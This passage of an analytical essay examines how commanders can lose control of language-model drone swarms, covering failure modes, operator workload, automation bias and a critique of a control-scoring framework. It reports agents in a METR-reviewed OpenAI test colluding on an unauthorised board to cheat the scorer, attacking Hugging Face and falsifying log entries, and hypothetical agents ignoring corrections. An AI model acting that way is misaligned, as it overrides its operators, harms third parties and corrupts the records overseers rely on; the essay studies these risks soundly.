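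The third failure is that an agent can keep a belief after the operator contradicts it, even if it reasons correctly. Suppose an agent starts with even odds that a missile launcher is hidden in a wood. It then receives three reports, each four times as likely if the launcher is there as if it is not. The odds rise to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98%. The operator then says there is no launcher, which the agent treats as ten times as likely if the wood is empty. The odds are still 6.4 to 1, or 86%, so the agent keeps tracking the wood. But if all three reports came from one falsified feed, they should have counted as one. The odds would then have been 4 to 1 before the operator spoke and 0.4 to 1 afterwards, or 29%. Swarms are prone to this double counting because a report can reach a drone through several neighbours and look like several reports. Sahoo's remedy is to make the agent defer to an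 explicit override whatever its own estimate, which works only if the operator is right.

A series of small, permitted actions can also have an irreversible result. An agent watching the crossing might move a drone closer, switch on its radar, ask a second drone to measure the range, and send the coordinates to a waiting artillery unit. The operator has allowed each action separately, but the guns may fire before anyone has considered the whole sequence. In a swarm, a different member could take each step, so no single drone's record would look alarming. Sahoo therefore proposes a limit on irreversible actions for the group as well as for each agent.

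Over a long mission, the operator's knowledge of the swarm goes out of date. The operator may believe that drone 4 is watching the bridge when it has taken over a lost neighbour's task and is now above a village. An order to stay in place and jam all radio traffic would be reasonable at the bridge, but over the village, a drone that follows it exactly could cut off an ambulance service, which the operator did not want.

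The sixth failure is a cascade between members. Suppose an enemy captures one drone and makes it send strange messages. Its neighbours detect this and require extra confirmation before acting on any message, including the commander's orders relayed by other drones. Their slow responses then look abnormal to other drones, which start requiring extra confirmation too. Each drone responds reasonably to what it detects, but the commander loses control of the whole group. Sahoo adds that an enemy might not need to capture a drone, since faked signs of odd behaviour could cause a swarm to isolate healthy members. The proposed defence is for drones to report a neighbour's odd behaviour to the operator instead of requiring extra confirmation themselves, but that needs a working link and an operator with time to look.

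These failures can reinforce one another. In Sahoo's mission, the drone that has gathered the most false evidence also dilutes the correction. The commander resets the drone's beliefs, and the swarm is back to normal 22 minutes after the false data arrived. Sahoo wrote the mission to illustrate the proposed safeguards, so the swarm's recovery is not evidence that they would work.

### Which of the failures are new

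Sahoo's introduction claims that each of these agents' capabilities brings a failure with "no analogue in traditional military automation". The paper's own table is more cautious and allows a limited analogue for one failure and a partial one for another. Even that understates how much fixed software can do:

| Failure | Older analogue, according to Sahoo | Can it occur with fixed software? |
|---|---|---|
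| Misread order | None | Only in a narrow form, such as a valid command sent in the wrong mode |
| Correction without effect | None | Yes, if an automatic function undoes the correction |
| Belief that resists the operator | None | Yes, if a filter rejects data that conflict with what it already holds |
| Small steps to an irreversible result | Limited | Yes, but only through steps that somebody programmed |
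| Outdated operator picture | Partial | Yes |
| Cascade between members | None | Yes, if members react to one another's behaviour |

Software can override people's corrections without a language model or an elaborate world model. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight software that relied on a faulty sensor pushed the nose down again after the pilots had trimmed it up. Cascades are also an old problem. In the North American blackout of August 2003, protective equipment disconnected overloaded power lines. This overloaded other lines, which then disconnected as well. Russia's V2U drones can produce a small cascade when one attacks out of turn and its followers do the same.

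*The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled*, a passage on the Isegoria blog, describes how an accidental command switched on an American military drone boat's autonomy software before the boat was far enough out to sea. Engineers then added a physical button to block such commands and made the boats display their operating mode prominently. The display suggests that people nearby had not known which mode the boat was in.

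Of the ways commanders lose control of a swarm, misread orders are arguably the newest for machines, since fixed software doesn't interpret sentences. Armies have long faced the problem with people. At Balaclava in 1854, the British Light Brigade charged the wrong guns after its commanders misunderstood an ambiguous written order. In this respect a language-model agent is more like a subordinate than a missile. Armies have long had subordinates repeat an order back before acting on it, but this is less reassuring with an agent, which may repeat the order correctly and then plan something else.

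The biggest change is that failures are harder to find in advance. A language-model agent can use a plan nobody has seen before to stop a correction from taking effect, describe the plan as compliance, and obey when a tester repeats the order.

### Failures in groups of language-model agents

Evidence on how such groups fail comes mostly from office and programming tasks. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,642 records from seven systems in which several agents work together on coding, mathematics and general tasks. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7% across the systems. Six experts closely read about 150 of the records to develop a list of 14 types of failure, and a language model then labelled the full collection. Its labels mostly agreed with those of human experts.

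Several of the types resemble Sahoo's failures. Agents departed from the task's requirements in 11.8% of all the failures found, went ahead on a wrong assumption when they should have asked in 6.8%, and acted inconsistently with their own reasoning in 13.2%. The last type is the closest to an agent accepting a correction but not carrying it out. In another 12.4%, agents didn't recognise that the task was complete. In a programming task this wastes computer time, but a Swarmer bomber, which attacks until it detects that its target is gone, could keep attacking a target it had already destroyed.

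Agents also failed to pass on routine information. In one case, an agent responsible for a phone service had the required username format but did not send it to its supervisor, which did not request it, so the group kept trying to log in with the wrong username. Such withholding made up only 0.85% of failures, and all breakdowns between agents made up about a third. Flaws in system design accounted for 44%, and poor checking of results for most of the rest.

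Cemri and colleagues improved the systems by changing their design while keeping the same model. In a simulated software company called ChatDev, one agent could end a discussion without the agreement of the "chief executive" agent. Giving the chief executive the final word raised the success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%. Many failures remained. The models were mostly GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the failure rates are a poor guide to the agents a military would buy now. Most of the failures were also cases of agents doing their tasks badly, with no person trying to regain control. The more durable finding is that performance depends on how the agents are organised as well as on the quality of each one, so a better model would not be enough on its own.

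*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group, using the same tools and computing budgets, to measure how much a group's structure affects its errors. Groups whose agents worked separately, with nobody checking the results before combining them, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. Groups with a central coordinator that checked the work amplified them by a factor of 4.4. The agents in the first kind of group did not talk to one another, so the larger figure measures the effect of missing checks, not the spread of errors from agent to agent. The result still bears on DARPA's plan to do without a central orchestrator, because the peers in DICE would have to do the checking themselves.

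The kind of task made as much difference as the structure. Compared with a single agent, groups did up to 80.8% better on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and up to 70% worse on planning in which each step depends on the one before. Military missions include both work that divides easily, such as searching a valley, and work that does not, such as disabling an air-defence radar before the bombers arrive.

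Letting agents discuss their answers doesn't always correct errors either. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises research in which pressure to agree during a debate suppressed correct minority views. For example, if seven drones see a lorry from above and an eighth, flying lower, sees a red cross on its side, the swarm could discard the eighth drone's correct reading. Investigators may also be unable to trace a failure to one cause, since *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that several causes can interact to produce it.

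### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in a civilian test formed a group against their operators' intentions. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, describes how some of the agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could contact one another. These were usually agents that had been given an impossible task by mistake. About 1,200 agents joined an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

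Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it, though some perhaps only briefly. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. The 90% rate can't be generalised to all agents, because most of the tens of thousands never used the board, and most of those that did were already cooperating to cheat.

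The group also developed a division of labour that no one had designed. At first, one agent sent about 20% of all the assignments on the board, and agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. By 11 July that agent's share had fallen to about 5% as other coordinators became more active, so stopping it alone would probably not have stopped the group. Activity against Hugging Face fell after a large number of runs ended on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators that METR identified. But many other agents stopped then too, and the attack had produced little of use to the agents, so the timing does not show that removing the coordinators would have been enough.

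In about 7% of the records it evaluated, METR also found small falsified passages that made it look as if agents had run a different command. This is worse for an operator than having outdated information, because the log they would use to correct it may be false.

This cascade spread because agents trusted each other, whereas Sahoo's spreads through suspicion, so a safeguard against one could make the other worse. If agents readily cut off neighbours that behave oddly, fewer would follow a bad example, but an enemy could more easily break up the swarm by making healthy members look odd. Reporting odd behaviour to a person avoids this dilemma only if agents do report it, and these agents mostly joined in instead.

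The incident shows that agents meant to be kept apart may not stay apart, and that they can recognise a boundary and cross it together. It is much weaker evidence about weapons. The agents were in a hacking test, many had tasks that they could not complete honestly, and the main model involved was an unusually persistent one that OpenAI used internally. No commander was sending corrections, so the incident doesn't show whether the agents would have obeyed them. Drones also have limited fuel and radio range, which would make it harder for hundreds of them to find one another and change their mission. On the other hand, a commander may be unable to contact a drone in flight, whereas a company can end a run on its own computers. Drones that follow fixed coordination software could not have done what these agents did, because they cannot invent a new joint project.

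METR's account also has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public information. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. The investigators took no payment for the work and stand by their conclusions.

### Jamming, false data and opposing swarms

An enemy can cause a loss of control without exploiting any weakness of language models, most simply by jamming. Suppose jamming splits eight drones into groups of five and three. Each group re-auctions the other's tasks, so both may attack the same target. If the commander then cancels the mission but reaches only the five, they fly home while the other three continue with the whole task list. A cancelled task has to stay cancelled for every drone, but no coordination rule can ensure that while the link is down.

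Armies respond to jamming by having drones make more decisions on board. Oktenli, writing for the Lieber Institute, describes a steady shift towards this in Ukraine as electronic warfare cuts the links between operators and drones. An operator may then be unable to call off an attack, as with Auterion's drones.

Falsified data can do more damage than jamming because nobody notices that anything is wrong, and it can affect even drones with fixed software. Suppose the drones reject any position signal that jumps by more than 10 metres in one second. An enemy who shifts the signal by 1 metre a second never triggers the check, and after ten minutes the swarm's map is 600 metres off. The location it marks as an arms depot may now be a market. Comparing positions with other drones doesn't help if they all receive the same false signal. Procedures for tolerating Byzantine failures don't help either,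 because every drone accurately reports what it receives. Oktenli describes a slower version, in which an enemy distorts a swarm's picture of its surroundings over weeks while the internal records remain consistent and the probability estimates look orderly. An investigator reading those records after a strike on the market would find what looked like a well-run attack on a depot.

When two swarms meet, each reacts to the other. Hälterlein cites the concern that these interactions could produce unpredictable events and escalate a conflict. As a simple model, suppose Blue's software launches an average of 1.5 drones for every Red drone it detects, while Red's launches 0.8 for every Blue one. Each full exchange multiplies the number launched by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so one stray drone leads to a launch of about 38 after 20 exchanges. If each side takes a second to react, this happens in 40 seconds.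 Real swarms would run out of drones, and radars would take time to detect each launch. Two swarms with Red's setting would de-escalate, but escalation depends on the product of both sides' settings. Since each side knows only its own, neither army could find the problem by testing only its own swarm.

Parts of such an encounter already work without people. The American company Fortem Technologies says its SkyDome system captured five incoming drones with five interceptor drones, planning and coordinating every interception without human involvement (Defence Industry Europe, *Fortem conducts autonomous counter-drone swarm test using AI-powered SkyDome system*). The incoming drones were flying pre-programmed missions, so the test shows that a defending group can act at machine speed but not what happens when the attackers also react at that speed. A person could break the loop by approving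 each launch, but the side that waits may lose its drones to the side that doesn't. The pressure on both sides to skip approval is a stronger reason to worry about escalation than any particular software fault.

### Why a swarm could be safer than separate pilots

Coordination can also prevent mistakes. Suppose five drones look at the same vehicle. Each has a 10% chance of taking a bus for a tank and a 90% chance of recognising a real tank, and their errors are independent. The composition rule then makes an enormous difference:

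| Rule for attacking | Chance of attacking a bus | Chance of attacking a real tank |
|---|---|---|
| One drone decides | 10% | 90% |
| Any one of five may attack | 41% | over 99.9% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 99% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |

Five pilots who each attack on their own judgement follow the second rule. If they are no better at recognising tanks than the drones, the chance that at least one of them attacks the bus is 41%. Requiring three of five votes in a swarm reduces that chance to less than 1%, and the swarm still attacks almost every real tank. Requiring all five votes makes an attack on the bus even less likely, but the swarm then misses four in ten tanks, and a commander under attack would be tempted to loosen the rule.

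The benefit depends on errors being independent. If all five drones use the same camera angle and recognition program, they will tend to be wrong together, and the error rate will move back towards a single drone's 10%. Pilots' errors aren't fully independent either, since a bad briefing can mislead all of them. But drones from different manufacturers, or with different kinds of sensor, could plausibly achieve much of the reduction. Two pilots could also confirm each other's targets, so the advantage comes from the rule, not from removing people. Software makes the rule easy to apply when there are many targets and little time.

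Swarms can also keep working when a member fails. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) tested this with language-model agents that share their findings through a common store. Adding an agent that failed at every step to seven healthy ones left the group's score unchanged at 19.4%. The design assigns no jobs to particular agents, so no agent waits for the one that fails. But the faulty agent produced only error messages and published nothing, so the test covers only silent failures. An agent that published convincing falsehoods could do much more harm, because the healthy agents build on what is in the store.

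A well-designed swarm could make fewer wrong attacks on average than the same number of separate pilots, but more in the worst case. A pilot who mistakes a bus for a tank usually does so once, but a fault in a swarm's shared recognition software can make its members repeat the mistake with every bus they encounter until someone notices and manages to reach them all.

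## How many machines one person can supervise

A fault that repeats across a swarm continues until somebody notices it, and one person can watch only so many machines. Researchers call the number of robots one operator can handle the "fan-out". In an armed swarm, the operator may first reach another limit, the number of attacks a person can consider carefully.

### The fan-out formula

The usual formula compares how long a machine can work alone with how long the operator needs to deal with it:

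fan-out = (time a machine can work alone ÷ time per interaction) + 1

If a drone can search for 60 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and giving the instruction takes 10 seconds, the operator can instruct six other drones while the first one searches. The fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can supervise without making any of them wait, is therefore 60 ÷ 10 + 1 = 7. With an eighth drone, each one would wait 10 seconds for its instruction in every round. Doubling the search time to 120 seconds raises the fan-out to 13, and so does halving the instruction time to 5 seconds.

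The number of machines one person can supervise varies a great deal with the task. In early work by Olsen and Wood, summarised in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), people assigned goals to simulated robots searching an area. Adding robots brought diminishing returns after about eight, but Olsen and Wood expected this number to change with the task. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), consider it impractical to name one swarm size that a person can manage.

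The formula also uses only averages. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning physical tasks would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one person's time, depending on the task. The paper warns that such averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long the waits can be.

In a military swarm, alerts will often come at the same time because they have a common cause. If a column of vehicles comes out of a wood, all seven drones in the first example may need a decision at once. If the operator takes 10 seconds over each decision, the last drone waits a minute, and at 60 km/h it flies a kilometre in that time. Ten seconds may be enough to send a drone to a new search area but not to work out whether a vehicle is a bus.

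### One operator and 25 armed drones

Suppose 25 drones each propose one target every five minutes, and an operator needs 30 seconds to approve or reject each one. That creates 750 seconds of work every 300 seconds. The operator can review ten proposals in that time, leaving 15 waiting. After 20 minutes, 60 proposals are waiting, which would take another half hour to review, and many of those targets will have moved.

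If the army keeps all 25 drones and all their proposals, it has three choices:

| Choice | Time per target | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Three operators | 30 seconds | Two more trained people, each busy 83% of the time |
| One 30-second approval for every five targets | 6 seconds | A mistake about one target is easy to miss among the others |
| A shorter look at each target | 12 seconds | No time for anything else, including watching the swarm |

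Even with three operators, if all 25 proposals arrived together, the last would wait four and a half minutes for an answer. The army could fly only ten drones or have the software propose fewer targets, but then it would lose much of what it bought the swarm for. Drones can also circle until the operator is ready, as Pasika's do, if they have enough battery and nobody is shooting at them.

Extra operators and group approval both require planning. If an army plans for neither, each target will probably get less scrutiny, because an operator with a growing queue will tend to spend less time looking at each one.

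### OFFSET and the swarm of 100 robots

The best-known evidence that one person can handle many more machines comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that tested swarms in mock towns on American military bases. One team, led by Raytheon BBN, designed its system for one operator to supervise up to 250 vehicles. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), the team's final fleet of 183 vehicles consisted of 44 ground robots and 139 small drones.

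In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker measured the workload of the team's two "swarm commanders" at the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm.

The commander worked in a closed room, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a 3D model of the town. The team had written a mission plan beforehand, and the commander started each phase with a signal. The commander could also order a "tactic", such as surveying the outside of a building, and let the software pick suitable vehicles nearby. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares these tactics to the plays a quarterback chooses and adjusts in American football.

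The vehicles searched the town for printed tags that stood for civilians, enemies, explosive devices and a high-value target. A camera read each tag, and software looked up what it meant. Vehicles "neutralised" enemies over Bluetooth, and some tags could neutralise vehicles in the same way. The robots made no lethal decisions, and the commanders never had to judge from poor video whether someone was carrying a rifle or a spade. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects might make more errors and increase the commander's workload.

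The researchers measured workload with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, along with a microphone and a noise meter. An algorithm turned the readings into a score every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable scores from 12 shifts, 377 (3.1%) reached that level. The paper gives 3.19%, apparently because the researchers divided by the number of normal scores instead of the total.

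The peaks were much higher than the average. On 16 November, the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible while visitors watched for about 35 minutes, and 16.2% of the scores from that period were in overload. The longest continuous overload of the exercise lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, when communications kept failing. Adams considers such peaks manageable because they pass. That is reasonable for a search, but an armed swarm could carry out many attacks in four minutes.

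The figure of 100 robots also needs explaining. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 74 real vehicles during the visit and 103 different vehicles after the team added 30 simulated ones. These totals include every vehicle that took part, even if they were not all moving at once. On 17 November, more than 100 simulated vehicles had tasks at the same time. The largest real fleet, with 140 vehicles in the launch area, had two commanders. Other people watched for safety, changed batteries and told the commander which tactics to order.

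Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017, so ordinary soldiers would probably find the job harder. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task, even though the commander's job is largely visual. Stress may have pushed some scores too high, because it raises heart rate. The true share of overload could therefore be above or below 3.1%.

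One person could run so many vehicles because one order covered many of them. On the visitors' day, a single tactic was meant to send out nearly 60. If such an order takes a minute to prepare, it takes the operator about one second per vehicle. If each vehicle then works alone for ten minutes, the formula gives a fan-out of 600 ÷ 1 + 1 = 601, although nobody could know what that many machines were doing.

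When the commanders had to pick vehicles one by one, the advantage disappeared. One described feeling "red lined", and one said they could no longer pay attention to higher-level tasks. In one shift, a commander had to launch only simulated drones from a list that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. A workload score doesn't measure whether a commander's picture of the swarm is correct. In one case, the position data arrived at least half a minute late. "We were flying blind," the commander said, but the team kept giving the vehicles tasks.

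### What people notice in larger swarms

In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional pilots used a three-dimensional model much like the one in OFFSET to supervise 5 to 15 simulated drones that were inspecting buildings. With 5 to 10 drones, the pilots maintained situational awareness, meaning they knew what was happening, what it meant and what was likely to happen next. With more drones, their workload rose and they increasingly reacted to problems instead of following the fleet.

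Six pilots are too few to establish a firm limit, and nobody was jamming or shooting at their drones, so the limit may be lower than ten in combat. The result is compatible with OFFSET's, because a commander who responds only to warnings can have a normal workload without knowing what most of the swarm is doing. Relying on warnings may be acceptable for an unarmed search, since software can warn of a low battery or a blocked route. But it can't warn of a mistake it doesn't detect, such as labelling a bus as a tank.

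The number of drones also changes during a mission, as some crash and others arrive. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and the viewers had to report its colour and rate their workload. People often rated their workload higher after a small decrease in the number of drones than when the number stayed the same. After a small increase, they tended to rate it lower. When the number changed by eight, the effects on workload faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

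These effects were modest, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most of this kind of monitoring. Still, the results suggest that losing two drones from a swarm of 20 may not immediately make the operator's job easier, and that merging two swarms mid-mission could make the operator miss more.

### Automation bias

An operator can have enough time and still fail to check what the software recommends. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. In an experiment published in 1999 by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to point out, compared with 3% for students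 without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

The experiment tested students in a simulator, not soldiers, and the rates will differ with training and display design. But it shows how many errors an approval step could miss. Suppose a swarm proposes 100 targets, ten of them wrongly, and the operator accepts 65% of the wrong ones. The operator then approves six or seven bad attacks and stops three or four. This is better than no check, but it gives much less protection than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

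People have made this kind of mistake with real weapons. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile, and the battery's crew shot it down, killing both airmen.

Operators can lose situational awareness when they have too little to do as well as when they have too much. Verbruggen reports that supervising a system tires people less than controlling it directly, but bores them more and makes their attention drift. If they then have to take over in an emergency, they first need time to work out what is going on. A swarm designed for "minimal operator intervention", a phrase from the Pentagon's Swarm Forge solicitation, could leave its operator badly prepared to do so.

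Swarms are also difficult to supervise because they take time to settle after an order, and a second order during that time can make things worse. For example, repeated orders to regroup can break up a swarm that is already partly scattered. Researchers call the skill of waiting "neglect benevolence". It is hard to learn because it goes against an operator's instinct to act when something looks wrong. The operator must also distinguish a swarm that is still settling from one that is about to attack the wrong place.

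Operators can also trust a machine too little. An operator who has seen several false alarms may reject a correct warning, so training people simply to distrust the software would not solve the problem.

### Approving each target or approving a mission

Since one person can't review 25 drones' targets individually, the obvious solution is to command the swarm as a unit. The operator approves a mission, and the software handles the separate attacks. Whether this preserves human judgement over each attack depends on what the operator approved.

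There is a good case for approving targets as a group. A company commander who orders an assault on a trench doesn't approve every shot, and few people would say he has given up control of the attack. A group decision can also be better informed. Suppose 20 armoured vehicles are parked at a depot. Officers could spend an hour studying the whole site before launch and notice that one end borders a clinic. An operator who approved the vehicles one by one as the drones arrived might have 12 seconds for each and see only a close-up. The OFFSET commanders described a similar problem with picking robots, rather than targets. They complained that attending to individual robots left them little attention for the mission as a whole.

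However, the comparison with a company commander has a serious weakness, because his soldiers also exercise judgement and can hold their fire if the men in the trench raise their hands. In a swarm, software replaces the soldiers, and it may not recognise a surrender. If nobody reviews the individual attacks, the only decision a human makes is the commander's general one.

Small error rates also add up across a group. If the software identifies each of 20 targets correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is 36%. A person who approves the whole group without checking each target will therefore approve at least one mistake 64% of the time.

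A group order may not express the commander's own intentions. Verbruggen expects that operators will mostly control swarms by choosing from "playbooks" of ready-made tactics, and argues that these reflect what the designers wanted. A swarm commander who can only choose from ready-made tactics is closer to an operator of the Patriot air-defence system, who picks from modes that its designers programmed, than to a commander using the Aegis naval air-defence system. Aegis commanders write rules before a mission for how the ship may use the system in particular situations.

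Starting a large mission can also be too easy. In the Oregon State University interview, Adams says that workload rose while a commander prepared a play but hardly changed when one launched a mission plan, which took only the press of a button. The order that committed the most vehicles therefore took the least work. One commander told the researchers that a single wrong signal at launch could have very bad consequences, yet there was little to do and no real way to amend the plan. If the swarm were armed, a low workload at launch would not show that the commander had thought about the attack.

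Approving a list of targets is very different from approving a description of targets. A person who looks at 20 identified vehicles and approves the list has judged each attack, provided that they looked long enough and nothing important changes before the strike. A person who orders the destruction of any tank in a valley during the next half hour has judged the valley and the type of target, while software judges each attack. This second kind of order is level 4 on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale if somebody supervises and can still abort, and level 5 if nobody can.

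An army could combine individual and group approval. Suppose 17 of the 25 proposals in the earlier example are tanks in a column on an open road, and the other eight are vehicles near houses. The operator could spend 60 seconds on the column as a group and 30 seconds on each of the others, which adds up to 300 seconds. But the software will have to sort the proposals first, because there is so little time. If it puts a bus in the column by mistake, the operator has about three and a half seconds per vehicle to notice the error.

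## Measuring human control during a mission

An operator with three and a half seconds to check a vehicle and one with a minute are both "in the loop", but the second has far more control. Control can also change during a mission, such as when jamming weakens a link or the operator loses track of the drones. Sahoo therefore proposes treating control as a quantity that rises and falls. The paper gives each of its six control failures a score from 0 to 1, and software would restrict the swarm whenever the lowest score fell too far.

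*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the U.S. National Defense University, also calls for real-time diagnostics of a system's precision, response time and ability to recover. Sahoo's proposal is easier to examine because it includes formulas.

### Six scores and five levels of restriction

| Score | Formula | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
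| Interpretation | 1 − (sum of the distances between intended and actual meaning ÷ number of test orders) | 0.7 |
| Correction | (actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change) ÷ target ratio, capped at 1 | 0.6 |
| Belief | 1 − (largest gap between agent's and operator's confidence ÷ maximum gap), never below 0 | 0.6 |
| Budget | 1 − (irreversibility spent ÷ irreversibility budget), never below 0 | 0.3 |
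| Freshness | 1 − (time since last synchronisation ÷ maximum time), never below 0 | 0.5 |
| Coherence | agents that respond correctly and follow their orders ÷ all agents | 0.7 |

The interpretation score measures how well the agent interprets orders. Each distance runs from 0, when the agent's interpretation matches the operator's meaning exactly, to 1, when it is completely different.

The correction score compares how much an agent changes its behaviour with how much the operator wanted it to change. If the operator moves a drone's search area by 500 metres and the drone shifts its search by 200 metres, the ratio is 0.4. To pass certification, an agent would need a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting the mission, and at least 0.6 for moderate ones.

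The belief score uses the largest disagreement between a drone and the operator on any question the system monitors. If a drone is 86% sure that a wood hides a missile launcher and the operator puts the chance at 10%, the gap is 0.76. With a maximum gap of 1, the score is 1 − 0.76 = 0.24.

The irreversibility budget limits how much an agent may do that nobody can undo. Each action has a score, from 0 for a database lookup to 1 for transmitting a weapons release, that counts against the budget. The commander sets the budget before the mission, and an agent that has used all of it must pause until a person authorises more. The swarm also has a collective budget.

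Freshness falls as time passes after the operator last confirmed an agent's summary of what it believes, has done and plans to do. Coherence depends partly on "control probes", which are small, harmless orders such as turning a secondary sensor slightly. The agent must not be able to tell a probe from a real order, or it could obey only the probes.

The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six, and it determines what the swarm may do:

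| Control Quality Score | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal operations | The mission continues |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | More checkpoints and probes |
| 0.4 to just under 0.6 | Restricted autonomy | Reversible actions only, with the budget frozen |
| 0.2 to just under 0.4 | Minimal autonomy | Agents protect themselves and hold position, and a person must authorise each action |
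| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Agents return to base, hold position or power down |

Software outside the agent's planner would enforce these levels by removing the agent's access to tools. Telling a language model to restrict itself would be much weaker, because the model's reasoning might lead it to disregard the instruction.

### Checking the eight-drone scenario

Sahoo illustrates the framework with the invented mission at the river crossing, in which false sensor data mislead three of eight drones and one of the three largely ignores the commander's correction. The scores are:

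| Minute | Interpretation | Correction | Belief | Budget | Freshness | Coherence | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

For minute 45, after a scheduled checkpoint, the paper gives only the total, 0.86. The swarm therefore goes from normal operations to elevated monitoring when the false data arrive, then to restricted autonomy when the drone ignores the correction, and back up after the commander resets its beliefs.

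The minimum is right in each row, but several component scores don't follow from the formulas. The target for the correction ratio must be 1 at the start, where a ratio of 0.92 gives a score of 0.92, and at minute 33, where 0.88 gives 0.88. But at minute 28 a ratio of 0.4 gives 0.67, so the target must be 0.6. The paper's separate certification limits for large and moderate corrections don't explain the change, since a ratio of 0.92 would get a full score against either limit.

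The correction score at minute 28 depends heavily on the choice of target. With a target of 1 throughout, it would be 0.40, the bottom of the range for restricted autonomy, and any further drop would suspend all offensive actions. With a target of 0.6, the score is 0.67, which is above the alert threshold of 0.6, so the drone that carried out only 40% of an order doesn't trigger the correction alert. Sahoo nevertheless describes both the correction and belief scores as below their thresholds at that point. Sahoo also attributes the fall to 0.58 to the ignored correction, but 0.58 is the belief score.

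Coherence should also have fallen, to 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875 rather than 1, because one of the eight drones was not following its last order. This wouldn't have changed the total, but the component meant to detect drones that aren't following orders missed the only one in the scenario.

A bigger problem is that the total score can't recover to 0.86 unless the commander raises the budget. The total can't exceed the budget score, which is 0.71 and can't rise by itself because spending only accumulates. With a budget of 5, a score of 0.71 means the agent has spent 1.45. A score of 0.86 would require a budget of about 10.4, more than double the original. The framework lets commanders top up a budget, but the scenario never mentions a top-up.

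Topping up the agent's budget would also have an odd effect on the measure. The commander would raise the "quality of control" score by allowing the agent to do more that can't be undone, even though everything it had already done would remain just as irreversible. The score measures how much of the budget is left, which is little evidence of control unless somebody had good reasons for the size of the budget.

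### What the minimum rule does

Taking the minimum of the six scores prevents high scores from hiding a low one. In the scenario, the average at minute 23 is 0.87, which would count as normal operations even though three drones had accepted false data. At minute 28 the average is 0.78, which would still have let the swarm take irreversible actions.

A weighted sum can hide a low score on one component of human control. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a sum to score how well a state understands a cyber weapon, can predict, override and audit it, and has time to stop it. The override has a weight of 30%, so a weapon with 0.60 for the override and full marks on everything else scores 0.88. That passes one of the paper's calculated thresholds, 0.875, although the same calculation requires about 0.93 for the override alone.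 Nayak and colleagues acknowledge the problem and require a separate check of each component. If the overall score were the lowest component score instead, the weapon would score 0.60.

A drawback of the minimum rule is that a low score on any one of the six components can restrict the swarm. If each component were above 0.8 for 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would be above 0.8 only 74% of the time.

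The irreversibility budget shows how strict the rule can be. Once an agent has spent more than 40% of its budget, its score is below 0.6 and it may take only reversible actions. It would therefore stop spending long before the budget ran out, so the rule that it must pause at that point would hardly ever apply. The alert is even less useful, since the swarm would already be at minimal autonomy when less than 30% of the budget is left and the alert is sent. An armed drone with a budget of 5 could release two weapons, or three if it had spent nothing on anything else. A commander who discovered this limit in combat would probably ask for a much larger budget.

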